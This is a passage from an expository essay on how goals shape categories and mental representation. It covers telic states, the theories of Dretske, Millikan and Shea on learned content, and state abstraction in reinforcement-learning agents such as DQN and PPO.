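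Taken strictly, that goal would create a separate state for every possible chance of coffee, even for 50% and 50.1%. Amir and colleagues therefore propose that an agent ignores differences below some threshold, ε. This makes the states more realistic, but the resulting ties do not divide the distributions into separate sets, as the definition of a telic state requires. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, for example, a 50% chance ties with 58%, and 58% ties with 66%, but 50% does not tie with 66%. Their simulation avoids this problem by using fixed cut-offs, much as a school might give one grade to all marks between 60 and 70.

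### Learning to reach a preferred state

An agent also has to change its behaviour so that its experiences fall into a state it prefers. Amir and colleagues measure how far it has to go with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*h*) ln[*P*(*h*) / *Q*(*h*)]

The sum runs over all experiences *h* and is zero if the two distributions are identical. The *telic distance* from a policy to a state is the smallest divergence between any distribution in the state and the one the policy produces. The reason for using this measure is Sanov's theorem, a result in probability theory. As an agent with its present policy accumulates experiences, it becomes less likely to look, by luck, as if it were already in the preferred state. The greater the telic distance, the faster this probability shrinks.

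Let *P*\* be the nearest distribution in the preferred state, and let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in the policy. The agent repeatedly changes them by

Δθ = −η × the slope of *D*(*P*\* ‖ *P*<sub>θ</sub>) with respect to θ

where η is a learning rate. Each step makes the agent's typical experience a little more like *P*\*.

Suppose the walker passes the café on 20% of walks and prefers a state in which they pass it on 80%. The nearest distribution in that state raises the café routes to 80% in total and otherwise keeps the walker's habits. The distance is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8) = 0.83. If θ is the chance of taking a café route, the slope of the distance at θ = 0.2 is −0.8/0.2 + 0.2/0.8 = −3.75. With a learning rate of 0.02, one step raises the chance from 0.20 to 0.275 and reduces the distance to 0.60. The steps continue until the chance reaches 0.8. The rule does not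 favour one café route over another, because the walker has no preference between them.

### Which comes first, the states or the goal

In reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward, the designer usually defines the states before the goal. In a chess program, a state might include the positions of the pieces, whose turn it is and whether castling is still possible. The designer then adds a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A designer who wanted the program to lose could reverse the rewards without changing the states.

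Amir and colleagues connect this arrangement, in which states describe the world and rewards evaluate it, with David Hume's distinction between what is and what ought to be. In their framework, an agent has no states until it has a goal, so description and evaluation arise together. Someone crossing a busy road needs to distinguish a red pedestrian signal from a green one, while someone hailing a taxi needs to distinguish free taxis from occupied ones. Amir and colleagues see their proposal as an extension of reinforcement learning, since maximizing reward is one goal an agent could have. The contrast with reinforcement learning is also weaker for agents that learn from reward which situations to treat alike.

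The word "state" means something different in each approach. A chess state describes the board at one moment and contains what the program needs to choose a move. A telic state is a set of distributions over whole experiences. A walker halfway to the park still needs to know which street they are on to turn the right way, even if every route is equally good. Amir and colleagues suggest that an agent could choose its actions based on the telic state its past experience most likely belongs to. They acknowledge that this discards information and may not lead to the best choices.

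The paper presents the link between telic states and concepts as an analogy, and a telic state is not itself a concept of a kind of object, such as cups. One way to complete the analogy would be to group two objects together if swapping one for the other leaves the agent in the same telic state. A mug and a glass would then be equivalent for someone who wants a drink, but perhaps not for someone packing a rucksack.

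### What the walker has to know already

To sort the routes by whether they offer coffee, the walker must know which streets lead past the café. Amir and colleagues assume that the agent has a fixed model of its environment, and they set aside how it acquires or updates that model. They recognise that a real agent's model will be imperfect. If the walker doesn't know that the café has closed, they will put some routes in the wrong state, just as Barsalou's dieter would misclassify brown bread. Wanting coffee more will not correct the mistake.

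This weakens the claim that description and evaluation arise together. The agent needs a model of the environment, which is a description, before it can work out which telic state a policy leads to. Learning that model also requires categories. No two walks are exactly alike, so a person can learn that a street leads to the café only by treating different views of it as the same street. Some of the walker's categories must therefore come from something other than the wish for coffee, perhaps from regularities in what the walker has seen or from earlier goals.

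A goal also involves a category. Amir and colleagues suggest defining many goals by a set of desired experiences, such as all the paths that lead out of a maze. Someone who wants coffee must count many different drinks as coffee. The mathematics derives a grouping of routes from such a category but doesn't explain how the person acquired that category. Dharmakīrti's opponents raised the same problem when they asked what makes effects the same.

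These earlier categories also help explain why people's concepts don't all disappear whenever their goals change. A walker who stops wanting coffee no longer needs to divide the routes in two, but can still recognise a café. Amir and colleagues say that the physical world and the agent's basic ways of sensing and moving limit how it can construct its states. They also expect the brain to keep representing different movements differently even when they serve the same goal, such as two ways of reaching for a button. Dharmakīrti's emphasis on habit suggests that habit also keeps concepts stable, much as repeated use makes some of Barsalou's categories permanent.

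A simulation in the appendix shows how telic states can change gradually. An agent moves along a corridor for 30 steps, aiming to finish near food on the right and avoid a puff of air on the left. Its possible policies fall into three states: those at least 10 percentage points more likely to end at the food than at the air puff, those for which the reverse is true, and the rest. The agent can change its policy by only a limited amount in one step. Moving the food slightly further away put the food state out of reach. The paper's algorithm then added an intermediate state between the agent's usual behaviour and the food state, making the food state reachable again.

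The agent kept most of its old categories and adjusted their borders. It could do this partly because the positions along the corridor were given to it in advance and did not change with its goal.

### The evidence so far

Most of the evidence Amir and colleagues offer comes from other people's experiments. Studies of animals and humans have found that activity in the hippocampus and nearby areas, which represents where an animal is, also depends on its goals. These findings count against a completely fixed map. But we would also expect them if the brain has a stable set of features and gives more weight to those that matter at the time, as in the attention models psychologists fitted to people sorting insects.

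Other research keeps the situations fixed and lets the goal determine which outcomes count as rewards. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025) reports experiments in which people could treat abstract, unfamiliar stimuli as rewards when their current goal required it, but learned less well from them. Goals can evidently change very quickly what people count as success. The results do not show that participants also regrouped the situations they were in, and the definition of a telic state does not explain why they learned less well.

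Some people in the category-learning experiments also learned distinctions that their task did not require. These distinctions proved useful when the task changed, but an agent that kept only its current telic states would have discarded them.

Amir and colleagues applied their learning rule to a choice between two levers, assuming that the agent wants to win a particular number of times. They found that the best policy pulls each lever as often as it appears in the nearest distribution that meets the target. They compare this with probability matching, the human tendency to choose each option about as often as it wins, but the two are not the same. Suppose the levers win 70% and 30% of the time and the agent wants to win 60% of its games. It must pull the better lever 75% of the time, since 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. A person who matched probabilities would pull it 70% of the time and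 win 58% of the games, so the rule gives the human figure only if the target is 58%.

The telic-state account also makes two predictions that nobody has yet tested. First, the brain should represent the motivational side of two sequences of events differently only if the person prefers one to the other. Second, an agent with telic states should outperform ordinary reward learners at certain long tasks, such as visiting a series of places, each within a time limit, before getting any food. A reward learner might have to keep track of which places it has visited, and with ten places there are 1,024 possible combinations. The telic agent would group together all the sequences that meet the requirements.

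But this prediction assumes that the telic agent already has a detailed representation of its goal, including the places and the time limits, while the reward learner has to discover them from occasional pieces of food. If the reward learner also knew the required order, it would only have to remember how many places it had visited and how long ago it had left the last one. A fair comparison would give the sequence to both agents or to neither.

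## What feedback makes a learned state represent

Suppose a hungry rat learns to press a bar when a light comes on, because pressing then brings food. A state of its brain now becomes active when the light comes on and leads it to press. That doesn't settle what the state represents, or when it would be wrong. Since the 1980s, several philosophers have argued that this depends on the state's history. On their view, the food caused the state to represent something as well as to help control behaviour.

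### How reward turns a signal into a representation

Fred Dretske developed this idea in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), and Stich's *Building Belief* (1990) explains it using the rat. Before training, the rat already has a perceptual state, *C*, that indicates the light. For Dretske, one thing *indicates* another only if the first never occurs without the second, so an indicator can't be wrong. If *C* sometimes occurs when the light is off, it doesn't indicate the light.

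Food then connects *C* to pressing the bar, because *C* indicates the light and pressing brings food when the light is on. In Dretske's view, this gives *C* the function of indicating the light, much as the metal strip in a thermostat has the function of indicating the temperature. Indication cannot be wrong, but a state can fail to perform its function, so *C* misrepresents if something other than the light later sets it off.

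Reward can also narrow what a state represents. In Rupert's example from *Representation and Mental Representation*, either a cow or a horse can activate a certain state in someone, so at first the state indicates only "cow or horse". The person then learns to fetch a milking stool when the state is active. This succeeds only with cows, so the state acquires the function of indicating cows, and it is in error if a horse later activates it.

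Dretske wanted to show that what a state represents can help to explain behaviour, even though nerve signals move the muscles. He distinguished a *triggering cause*, which sets a process going, from a *structuring cause*, which explains why the process runs as it does. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates this with a thermostat that turns on the heating at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The fall in temperature triggers the heating. The structuring cause is whatever somebody did, perhaps years ago, to connect the thermostat to the heating rather than the washing machine. Similarly, the light triggers the rat's press, but *C* leads to pressing rather than some other movement because *C* indicated the light during training.

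Ludwig objects that on this account the state acquires its content too late. *C* represents the light only once it controls pressing, so representing the light cannot explain how *C* came to control pressing, and only its earlier indication of the light can. The objection seems correct, but content can still explain why a particular press succeeds or fails.

### The light, the switch or the food

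In Stich's version of the apparatus, the experimenter closes a switch that turns on the light and closes a second switch, which connects the bar to the feeder. *C* therefore indicates that the light is on, that both switches are closed, that the experimenter is in the laboratory and that pressing will bring food. Reward could separate cows from horses because they came at different times, but it can't separate the light from the food, for the same reason that an error-correction rule can't choose between two features that always occur together.

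The same problem arises outside the laboratory. Stich imagines a dog called Fido whose owner is kind when sober but beats him when drunk. The owner fumbles with the lock when he is drunk, so Fido learns to hide in the basement when he hears fumbling. The state that makes him hide could represent the sound, the owner's drunkenness or the beating that follows.

Whether *C* is mistaken depends on what it represents, as with the toadstool that a prankster painted with black spots. If the experimenter turns on the light but leaves the bar disconnected, *C* is wrong only if it represents that pressing the bar will bring food.

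The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued that Dretske's attempt to join correlation to function fails. One difficulty is how strong the correlation has to be. If it must be perfect during learning, very few states in real animals will qualify. But if a weaker correlation is enough, each state correlates to some degree with many things, and Dretske needs another way to choose which of them the state represents.

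A learned state often represents something other than the feature it correlates with most strongly. Vervet monkeys have an alarm call for eagles, and other monkeys respond to it by looking up. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) imagines that clouds and aeroplanes cause most of these calls. Suppose that looking up always saves a monkey from an eagle, and that being caught is 1,000 times as bad as the effort of looking up. Looking up is then worthwhile if more than one call in 1,000 is genuine. If one in 50 is genuine, the monkeys do well to keep responding, even though each call is far more likely to come from a cloud or an aeroplane.

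### Looking at how the state is used

Ruth Millikan's *A Bet With Peacocke* focuses on what happens after a representation appears. Millikan distinguishes the representation's producer from its consumer, which is whatever responds to it. For Millikan, the representation's content is the condition that explains how consumers' responses succeeded in the past, when they succeeded in the way that kept the arrangement between producer and consumer going.

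Her main example is the honeybee. A bee that has found nectar does a dance that varies with the nectar's direction and distance. Other bees watch and fly to the corresponding place. A bee that follows a wrong dance might still find nectar because the wind blows it off course, or because someone traps it and carries it to flowers. These accidents don't affect what the dance represents, because they don't explain why dancing and following evolved. Followers also need clear air and fair weather, but the dance doesn't represent those conditions either, because it doesn't vary with them.

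On this account, the monkeys' call represents eagles, however many false alarms there are, because looking up helps only when there is an eagle. The rat's state represents that pressing the bar will bring food. Pressing succeeded because the bar was connected to the feeder, and the light was only a sign of that connection.

Considering how a state is used also helps with another of Stich's examples. Birds learn to avoid foul-tasting monarch butterflies, and so also avoid viceroys, which look the same but don't taste foul. For Dretske, a bird's state indicates "monarch" where there are no viceroys, and "monarch or viceroy" where both are common. Where viceroys are rare, there is no principled way to say which it indicates. But avoiding a viceroy has never spared a bird a bad taste. If the state's content depends on why avoidance succeeded, a bird that avoids a viceroy has made a mistake, whether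 viceroys are rare or common.

Millikan holds that even functions an individual acquires by learning derive from evolution. She compares learning to the growth of calluses. A violinist gets them on the fingertips of her left hand, and her identical twin, who plays the clarinet, gets one on her right thumb. Skin evolved to thicken where something rubs it, not to produce either pattern. In the same way, animals evolved ways of learning, and the states they acquire have new functions that depend on each animal's surroundings.

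Ruth Millikan applied this approach to concepts in *On Clear and Confused Ideas* (2000). She argued that having a concept of a thing is largely an ability to recognise it again through changing signs, so that what one learns about it on one occasion can be used on another. Someone may recognise a friend by her face, her voice on the telephone or her name in a letter. These signs have no feature in common, and two people can have a concept of the same friend while relying on different signs. If so, to identify what a learner's concept is of, we need to know both which features the learner responds to and what it uses them to find.

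Shea, Krug and Tobler (2008) use "concept" more strictly in *Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision making*. They argue that a concept has to be a part that a thinker can combine with other parts, so treating varied signs alike is not enough. In their example, a waiter writes down only the numbers of the dishes. The cook reads "142" and makes beef with rice, but no part of the number stands for beef. By this standard, the rat's state could represent that pressing will bring food even if the rat has no concept of food.

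### Shea's task functions

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) proposes a theory of such simpler states in animals and machines. It doesn't cover concepts in the strict sense, beliefs or conscious experience. Shea agrees with Millikan that content depends on what a state helps to achieve, but he doubts that a brain always has a distinct consumer, because many states usually interact to produce one action and signals run backwards and sideways as well as forwards. He therefore starts with what the whole animal or machine achieves.

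An outcome is a *robust outcome function* of a system if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and under a range of relevant external conditions. For example, getting nuts from a feeder is a robust outcome function of a squirrel that manages it despite wind and a slippery pole. If a ball shakes constantly until it reaches the bottom of a crater, reaching the bottom is not a robust outcome function, because the ball does the same thing whatever its surroundings are like.

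An outcome is a *stabilized function* if producing it has had effects that systematically help to explain why the system still produces it. This can happen in three ways: the outcome may have contributed directly to the evolutionary success of such systems, strengthened through learning the system's tendency to produce it, or, if the system is an organism, directly helped it to survive. A *task function* is a robust outcome function that is also either a stabilized function or something a designer intended the system to produce.

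Recent feedback is enough to give a learned behavior a function. A person in an experiment may learn to press a different key for each of two pictures because doing so earns points worth money. The points explain why the person now presses those keys, and we don't also need to explain why people want money. If a child learns to clap because it makes a parent smile, making the parent smile becomes a function of clapping, regardless of what role evolution played.

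Shea thinks that learning without feedback usually gives a state a much vaguer function. When an animal merely learns that two things go together, the resulting state has the function of tracking something useful, but not any particular thing. The function becomes more specific once the animal acts on the state and the results make it more or less likely to repeat the action.

A state's content then comes from its correlations with the world. Shea's notion of correlation is much weaker than Dretske's. It requires only that the state change the probability of some condition, which in the usual case means that

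*P*(condition | state) > *P*(condition)

and that this holds for the same underlying reason throughout the relevant setting. Almost any state correlates with many conditions in this sense. It represents those whose correlation with it directly explains how the system achieves its task functions. Shea calls this "unmediated explanatory information".

A frog that catches flies shows what "directly" rules out. Certain cells in its eye respond to small, dark, moving things and make it shoot out its tongue. The cells' correlation with such things helps explain how the frog gets fed only if we add that these things are usually flies. Their correlation with flies helps explain it without that addition, so the cells represent flies, even though the frog cannot tell a fly from a moving pellet.

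A learner can therefore use one feature to represent another. The capuchin monkeys that mistook a slice of watermelon for a person had probably been relying on reddish patches. But they had been rewarded based on whether a picture contained a person, so on Shea's account the state that guided their choices may have represented people, and been wrong about the watermelon. His account still allows animals to represent features such as colour, especially when one perceptual state influences many kinds of behaviour.

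### A machine that returns to its charger

Shea illustrates the theory with a simple machine that moves along a straight line. It has four internal states. One, *r*, varies with the machine's position, and another, *t*, with the location of a charging point. A third, δ, is the difference between them:

δ = *t* − *r*

The fourth, *a*, depends on δ and sets the machine's velocity. The machine slows down as δ shrinks and stops when it reaches zero.

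At first *t* changes at random from time to time, so the machine keeps going to different places. Eventually it happens to stop at the charging point. Recharging fixes *t* at its current value, and from then on the machine returns to the charging point from anywhere on the line. Returning there is a robust outcome, and past recharging explains why the machine keeps doing it. The machine has acquired a task function by learning. (Recharging also keeps it running, but the survival clause in Shea's definition covers only organisms.)

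Suppose the charging point is 8 metres from the start of the line and the machine is at 3 metres. This table shows what happens when everything works and when either of two things goes wrong:

| Situation | *r* | *t* | δ | Where the machine stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 3 | 8 | 5 | At 8 metres, where it recharges |
| *r* is always 2 too high | 5 | 8 | 3 | At 6 metres, 2 metres short |
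| Someone has moved the charging point to 10 metres | 3 | 8 | 5 | At 8 metres, 2 metres short |

Both failures leave the machine 2 metres from the charging point, but for different reasons. In the first, *r* misrepresents where the machine is. In the second, *r* is correct but *t* misrepresents where the charging point is. In both, δ is zero when the machine stops, so δ misrepresents the remaining distance. For Shea, talking about representation is useful because correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. This also partly answers Ludwig's objection, because the content does not have to explain how the machine came to be set up as it is.

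The state *r* may also correlate with other things, such as the brightness of the light if a lamp stands at one end of the line. But brightness helps to explain the machine's success only because it correlates with position, so *r* does not represent it. As a rough test, Shea suggests asking which correlation would most improve performance if it were stronger. Making *r* follow position more closely would help more than making it follow brightness more closely, since brightness is an imperfect guide to position.

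Some neuroscientists already use a similar approach. They work out which step-by-step procedures could produce a person's choices, then look for brain activity that varies with the quantities each procedure needs. Mack, Love and Preston did something similar when they used the SUSTAIN model to predict activity in the hippocampus. If Shea is right, these researchers are looking for the correlations that determine content.

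### Functions that harm the learner

Feedback can also stabilise behaviour that does the learner no good. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send an electric current into certain areas of their brains. Pressing the lever doesn't give the rat food or water or improve its chances of reproducing. But the current strengthens the tendency to press, so Shea concludes that the rat has acquired a new task function by learning.

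The state that guides the rat to the lever may be correct, since pressing does bring the current. The harm comes from a conflict between what learning has stabilised and what evolution or survival would favour. Evolutionary functions can also conflict with survival, as when some male spiders mate even though the female then eats them. Shea accepts that such states have real content, but thinks content explains most when evolution, learning and survival all favour the same outcome, as they usually do with food.

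The theory therefore cannot treat every harmful result of learning as a misrepresentation. If a trainer rewards the wrong outcome and the learner reliably produces it, the learner's states may represent its situation accurately. We can still criticise the outcome, but only by another standard, such as the trainer's intentions or the learner's health.

### A duplicate with no history

If lightning struck a swamp and by coincidence assembled an exact copy of the trained rat, the copy would press the bar when the light came on, just as the original does. But no reward has shaped the copy's behaviour, so theories that base representation on history imply that its states represent nothing. Ludwig raises a similar worry about people, arguing that we would still explain someone's actions by what they believed and wanted even if we became convinced that they had existed for only five minutes.

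Shea accepts the result for simple systems and argues that it is less strange than it sounds. He imagines two creatures formed by chance. One reliably catches moving objects, and the other reliably misses them, brushing them with the edge of its hand. The creatures' current dispositions alone give us no reason to call catching a success and missing a failure, and without success and failure, there is nothing for content to explain. Once a creature starts to learn from feedback, or its actions help to keep it alive, some outcomes count as successes and its states begin to represent. But on purely evolutionary theories, the copy's states would never represent anything, however long it lived and learned.

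Shea rejects the idea that we can avoid appealing to history by counting an outcome as a success if it would benefit the creature in future. Almost any outcome would be beneficial in some circumstances, he argues, and a future benefit cannot explain why the creature acts as it does now. His reply works well for rats and simple machines, but it does not answer Ludwig's example, since Shea allows that human thoughts may get their content without depending on history.

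### How precise the content can be

What a state is used for rules out some candidates for what it represents but leaves others. Artiga illustrates this with dragonflies in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*. Certain neurons respond to small moving targets and steer the dragonfly towards them, and it catches its prey about 95% of the time. For simplicity, he assumes that the prey are always mosquitoes. The neurons also correlate with patterns of light on the dragonfly's eye, but catching a pattern of light would not feed it. A mosquito, however, is nutritious, small enough to catch and not poisonous. All these properties help to explain the dragonfly's success, so it is harder to tell which of them the neurons represent.

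Artiga proposes that, of the target's three properties (being a mosquito, being small and being nutritious), the neurons represent the one that best explains why the others occur together. Being a mosquito explains why the target is both small and nutritious, while being small and being nutritious don't explain each other. On this proposal, the neurons therefore represent mosquitoes.

Proposals of this kind can pick out something the animal doesn't need. Shea describes a frog that lays its eggs in small pools of water, nearly all of which are in pitcher plants. The plants explain why certain sights and smells accompany the pools, but the eggs would do just as well in a suitable pool anywhere else. He concludes that the frog represents water. Artiga could reply that he considers only properties needed to explain the animal's success, and that being in a pitcher plant is not needed. But a dragonfly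 would also do just as well with another insect of the same size and food value, so it is not obvious that the explanation of its success needs the prey to be a mosquito.

Shea is willing to leave some contents imprecise. The charging machine behaves the same whether *t* represents "the charging point" or "a place worth reaching", so he sees no reason to insist on one answer. Artiga considers this a weakness, since scientists generally treat such states as having definite contents.

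More varied experience can make the content of a learned state more precise. When an animal chooses the more numerous of two groups of objects, that group often also has the greater total surface area. But if the animal has been rewarded for choosing the more numerous group across many kinds of objects and arrangements, only number explains all its successes. If the difference between two features never affected success, it remains indeterminate which one the state represents. This indeterminacy seems right for a machine with four internal states, and it gives a reason to vary the examples when training an animal to follow one feature and not another.

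### Whether adequacy could replace reference

In *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, Pesonen doubts that we need to ask what a mental state refers to. He compares mental representations to scientific models, which are often false in many details and useful because they leave things out. Someone at a restaurant table might use a saltshaker, a pepper mill and a mug to show where three Lithuanian cities lie. It would be pointless to ask whether, apart from this use, the pepper mill really represents Kaunas. The arrangement only has to be adequate for its purpose, and only as accurate as that purpose requires.

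Purpose is already central to Shea's theory, so the two views may largely agree about simple systems. Pesonen could say that the faulty charging machine's model is inadequate for getting it back to the charging point, and that *r* has a meaning only as part of that model. This is close to saying that *r* misrepresents the machine's position.

The difference is clearer when a false belief leads to success. Papineau describes a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream, not knowing that it has dried up, and finds a pool on the way. The belief was good enough for that trip, but for Papineau it failed in its function, which is to guide the monkey according to whether there is water in the stream. Pesonen could reply that a belief has to be adequate for repeated use, and that this one would soon fail. But to explain why it would fail, we have to mention that the stream is dry, which is a fact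 about the thing the belief seems to refer to. Pesonen himself says it would be surprising if a model supported correct and useful inferences without capturing something important about its target. His case is stronger for human concepts such as "tree", which people use for many purposes, so no single kind of success could settle what the concept refers to.

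## Game-playing agents that learn which situations to treat alike

Shea's charging machine comes with internal states for its own position and its target, but a program that learns a video game from the screen starts without any such states. It receives thousands of pixels many times a second and seldom receives the same screen twice, so it has to learn which differences between screens affect the score. Researchers can record all the activity inside such a program, so finding out which situations it treats alike is easier than with pigeons or people.

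### Learning from delayed reward

These agents use reinforcement learning. At each step the environment is in some state, and the agent chooses an action according to its policy, receives a reward (often zero) and moves to another state. The *value* of a state is the total future reward the agent can expect from there, usually with later rewards counting for less. Some methods learn values and choose the action expected to lead to the most future reward. Others, called policy-gradient methods, adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected.

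A common way to learn values is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate *Q* for each action in each state. After each action, the estimate changes by

Δ*Q* = α × (*r* + γ × *Q*<sub>next</sub> − *Q*)

where *r* is the reward, α is the learning rate and *Q*<sub>next</sub> is the highest estimate in the state that follows. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. This is the error-correction rule from animal conditioning with one addition. The learner corrects its prediction towards the immediate reward plus whatever it now expects from the next state.

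*Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) uses a grid of four squares as an example. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and gets a reward of 1 for moving into the top-right square. Suppose all the estimates start at zero, the learning rate α is 0.5 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent starts at the bottom left, moves up and then moves right into the goal. Its estimate for moving right from the top-left square rises to 0.5. The next time it moves up from the bottom left, it reaches a square where its highest estimate is 0.5, so its estimate for moving up rises by 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The agent has begun to learn that moving up leads to a reward, although the move itself has never brought one.

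### When two states are equivalent

*State abstraction* means treating several states as one because their differences do not matter for the task. It saves effort, because the agent can apply what it learns in one state to all the others in the group. Thomas Dean and Robert Givan gave an exact test for when states can be grouped in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (1997). In this test, known as *bisimulation*, two states *s* and *t* are equivalent if, for every action *a* and every group of equivalent states *C*,

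*r*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*t*, *a*)

*P*(next state in *C* | *s*, *a*) = *P*(next state in *C* | *t*, *a*)

Bisimulation groups two states together only if each action brings the same reward from both and is equally likely to lead to each group. Suppose an agent moves around a grid of four squares, next to a lamp that switches on and off at random. If the agent can see the lamp, there are eight states, two for each square. Bisimulation reduces them to four, because the lamp affects neither the rewards nor the moves.

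Without the lamp, bisimulation cannot merge any of the four squares. This table shows where each action leads:

| Square | Up | Right | Down | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | Top left | Bottom right | Stays | Stays |
| Top left | Stays | Goal, reward 1 | Bottom left | Stays |
| Bottom right | Goal, reward 1 | Stays | Stays | Bottom left |
| Top right (goal) | Stays | Stays | Bottom right | Top left |

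Dean and Givan's algorithm begins with a rough grouping and splits groups until every one passes the test. If it begins by grouping squares with the same immediate rewards, the top-left square gets its own group because it is the only square where moving right brings a reward, and the bottom-right square gets its own because it is the only one where moving up does. The bottom-left square and the goal start in the same group because no action from either brings an immediate reward. But moving up from the bottom-left square leads to the top-left square, while moving up from the goal doesn't lead to another square, so the algorithm separates them.

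Yet the top-left and bottom-right squares are obviously alike, since each is one move from the goal and they are mirror images. Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, extended Dean and Givan's approach to include such symmetries. An *MDP homomorphism* can relabel the actions as well as group the states. (MDP stands for Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task like this one.) If *m* is the relabelling, it has to satisfy

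*r*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*m*(*s*), *m*(*a*))

*P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = *P*(*m*(*s*′) | *m*(*s*), *m*(*a*))

for all states and actions. In the grid, *m* swaps the top-left square with the bottom-right one, "up" with "right" and "down" with "left". Moving right from the top left then corresponds to moving up from the bottom right, and both lead to the goal. Every other entry in the table also has a matching entry. The two squares become one state, which leaves three states instead of four, and the agent has to learn eight estimates instead of 16. It can solve this smaller problem and translate the solution back into moves on the original grid.

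Both definitions include the reward, so the groups depend on the goal. If the reward moves to the top-left square, the bottom-left and top-right squares become equivalent instead. The groups also depend on where each action leads, which is a fact about the environment, not about what the agent wants. Telic states, by contrast, group whole courses of experience only by how much the agent prefers them.

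Exact equivalence is rare in complicated tasks, so researchers continue to look for weaker conditions under which the best policy for the simplified problem is also best for the original. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a condition based on whether the values in the two problems are linearly related. All these methods help a designer who can describe the task mathematically. An agent learning from a screen has no such description, so any grouping has to emerge from its training.

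### The Atari agent and the purpose of concepts

In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind reported that one type of agent, the deep Q-network (DQN), had learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen and the score. It did at least as well as people on 29 of them. The agent was a neural network that took in the screen, estimated the value of each possible action, and corrected its connections using a version of the Q-learning rule.

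The researchers recorded the network's internal activity during games of Space Invaders and mapped the screens so that those producing similar activity lay close together. Screens with similar values tended to be neighbours, including some that looked quite different. For example, near the end of a level, when the defensive bunkers no longer matter much, screens with different bunkers could lie close together. Some screens that looked alike but had different values lay far apart.

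Part of this result follows from how the network works. Mnih and colleagues mapped the last internal layer, which feeds directly into the value estimates, so two screens that produce nearly the same activity there must get nearly the same estimate. But very different patterns of activity can also produce the same estimate, so it is informative that the network often gave screens of similar value similar internal states.

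In *What are concepts for, and how to deal with alien concepts*, Kaj Sotala (2015) used this agent to argue that concepts are tools for getting rewards. Suppose a certain action in one state brings food, and an animal can reach that state in one step from any of four others. Sotala expects the animal to develop a common concept for those four states. He also expects that concept to be closer to the concept of the food state than to the concept of a state many steps away. On this view, similarity between concepts reflects how much reward the animal can expect in each situation and how easily it can get from one to another.

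The argument also suggests how people decide whether a new feature belongs in an old concept. Before aeroplanes, hardly anyone needed to know whether owning land included the air high above it. Sotala guesses that people settled the question by considering what they already valued. High flights did landowners no harm, and asking each of them for permission would have made flying impractical. So height became part of the concept of land ownership when it began to affect things people cared about.

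However, the Atari agent is a poor test of how much concepts in general depend on reward. Its connections changed only in response to errors in predicting reward, so it had no other way to learn how to group screens. Sotala added that people seem to learn models of their surroundings without reward too, and that curiosity leads them to form concepts that summarise what they have seen. He thought reward might guide even this process, since people are curious about different subjects. But people's interests could differ for many reasons, and if satisfying curiosity counts as a reward, it is hard to find a concept that reward did not shape.

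A commenter on the post objected that much of concept formation is just connections growing stronger between neurons that are active together. The commenter granted that there may be something like reward for single neurons, but thought it would be a mistake to conclude that the whole individual is pursuing a reward. The objection fits category-learning experiments, in which some people learn which features go together even when this does not help with the current task. Sotala's argument is more convincing as an account of why people keep using certain concepts than of how every concept begins.

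Learning without reward can also help an agent get rewards. In Schwarcz (2026), *Factorization Regret Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space*, a network had to infer a hidden fact from observations whose meaning depended on other hidden facts. For instance, morning sunlight can mean your alarm is about to ring or you have slept through it, depending on the season. One part of the network chose an answer and was told only whether that answer was right. Another part learned to reproduce the observations, which required no reward.

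Together, the two parts learned to handle combinations of facts that had never occurred in training. The network learned considerably worse when Schwarcz removed the part that reproduced observations and relied on feedback about the answers to teach it how the facts interacted. The task was artificial and designed to make such interactions important, but it shows how an agent can use reward to learn what to look for and still depend on ordinary observation to learn how the relevant features interact.

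### Same maze, different groupings

Situations can be alike in their value or in the action an agent takes, and both matter for reward. In the four-square grid, the top-left and bottom-right squares have the same value, but the best move is "right" from one and "up" from the other. An agent that always starts by moving up takes the same action in the bottom-left and bottom-right squares, although the bottom-left square is further from the goal. Halvagal and colleagues tested which kind of grouping agents learn.

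The researchers used a maze that others had built to study mice. Reaching the goal required the right choice at six forks. The agents saw the maze from above and earned a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. Because the maze was simple enough to analyse exactly, the researchers could work out in advance which positions were equivalent under an MDP homomorphism. An agent that learned from a table that merged equivalent positions solved the maze faster than one that learned about every position separately.

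They then trained two neural networks on pictures of the maze. The networks had the same four internal layers and differed only in their outputs and how they learned. One was a DQN, which learns values. The other used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that also estimates values, but only to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. Both networks learned to solve the maze consistently.

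Halvagal and colleagues recorded each network's activity at every position and measured its similarity between each pair of positions. In the DQN, similarity was high for positions that were equivalent by symmetry and low for positions that shared only a best action. The PPO network showed the opposite pattern. Both networks had the same environment, reward and final performance, so none of these explains the difference in how they grouped positions.

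The comparison was meaningful because the two groupings largely differed. Only 2.4% of all pairs were symmetric, while 30% shared the best action. Of the symmetric pairs, 62% also shared the best action, but only 5% of the pairs that shared the best action were symmetric. Because of this overlap, the DQN would show some similarity between positions with the same best action even if it grouped positions only by symmetry. The overlap could not explain PPO's grouping, because very few of the pairs that shared the best action were symmetric.

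The difference probably comes from what each network has to produce. A DQN has to estimate values, which are the same for symmetric positions. A PPO network mainly has to choose moves, so it benefits from treating positions that require the same move alike. It also estimated values using the same internal layers, but less accurately than the DQN, which suggests that learning the policy shaped those layers more than learning values did.

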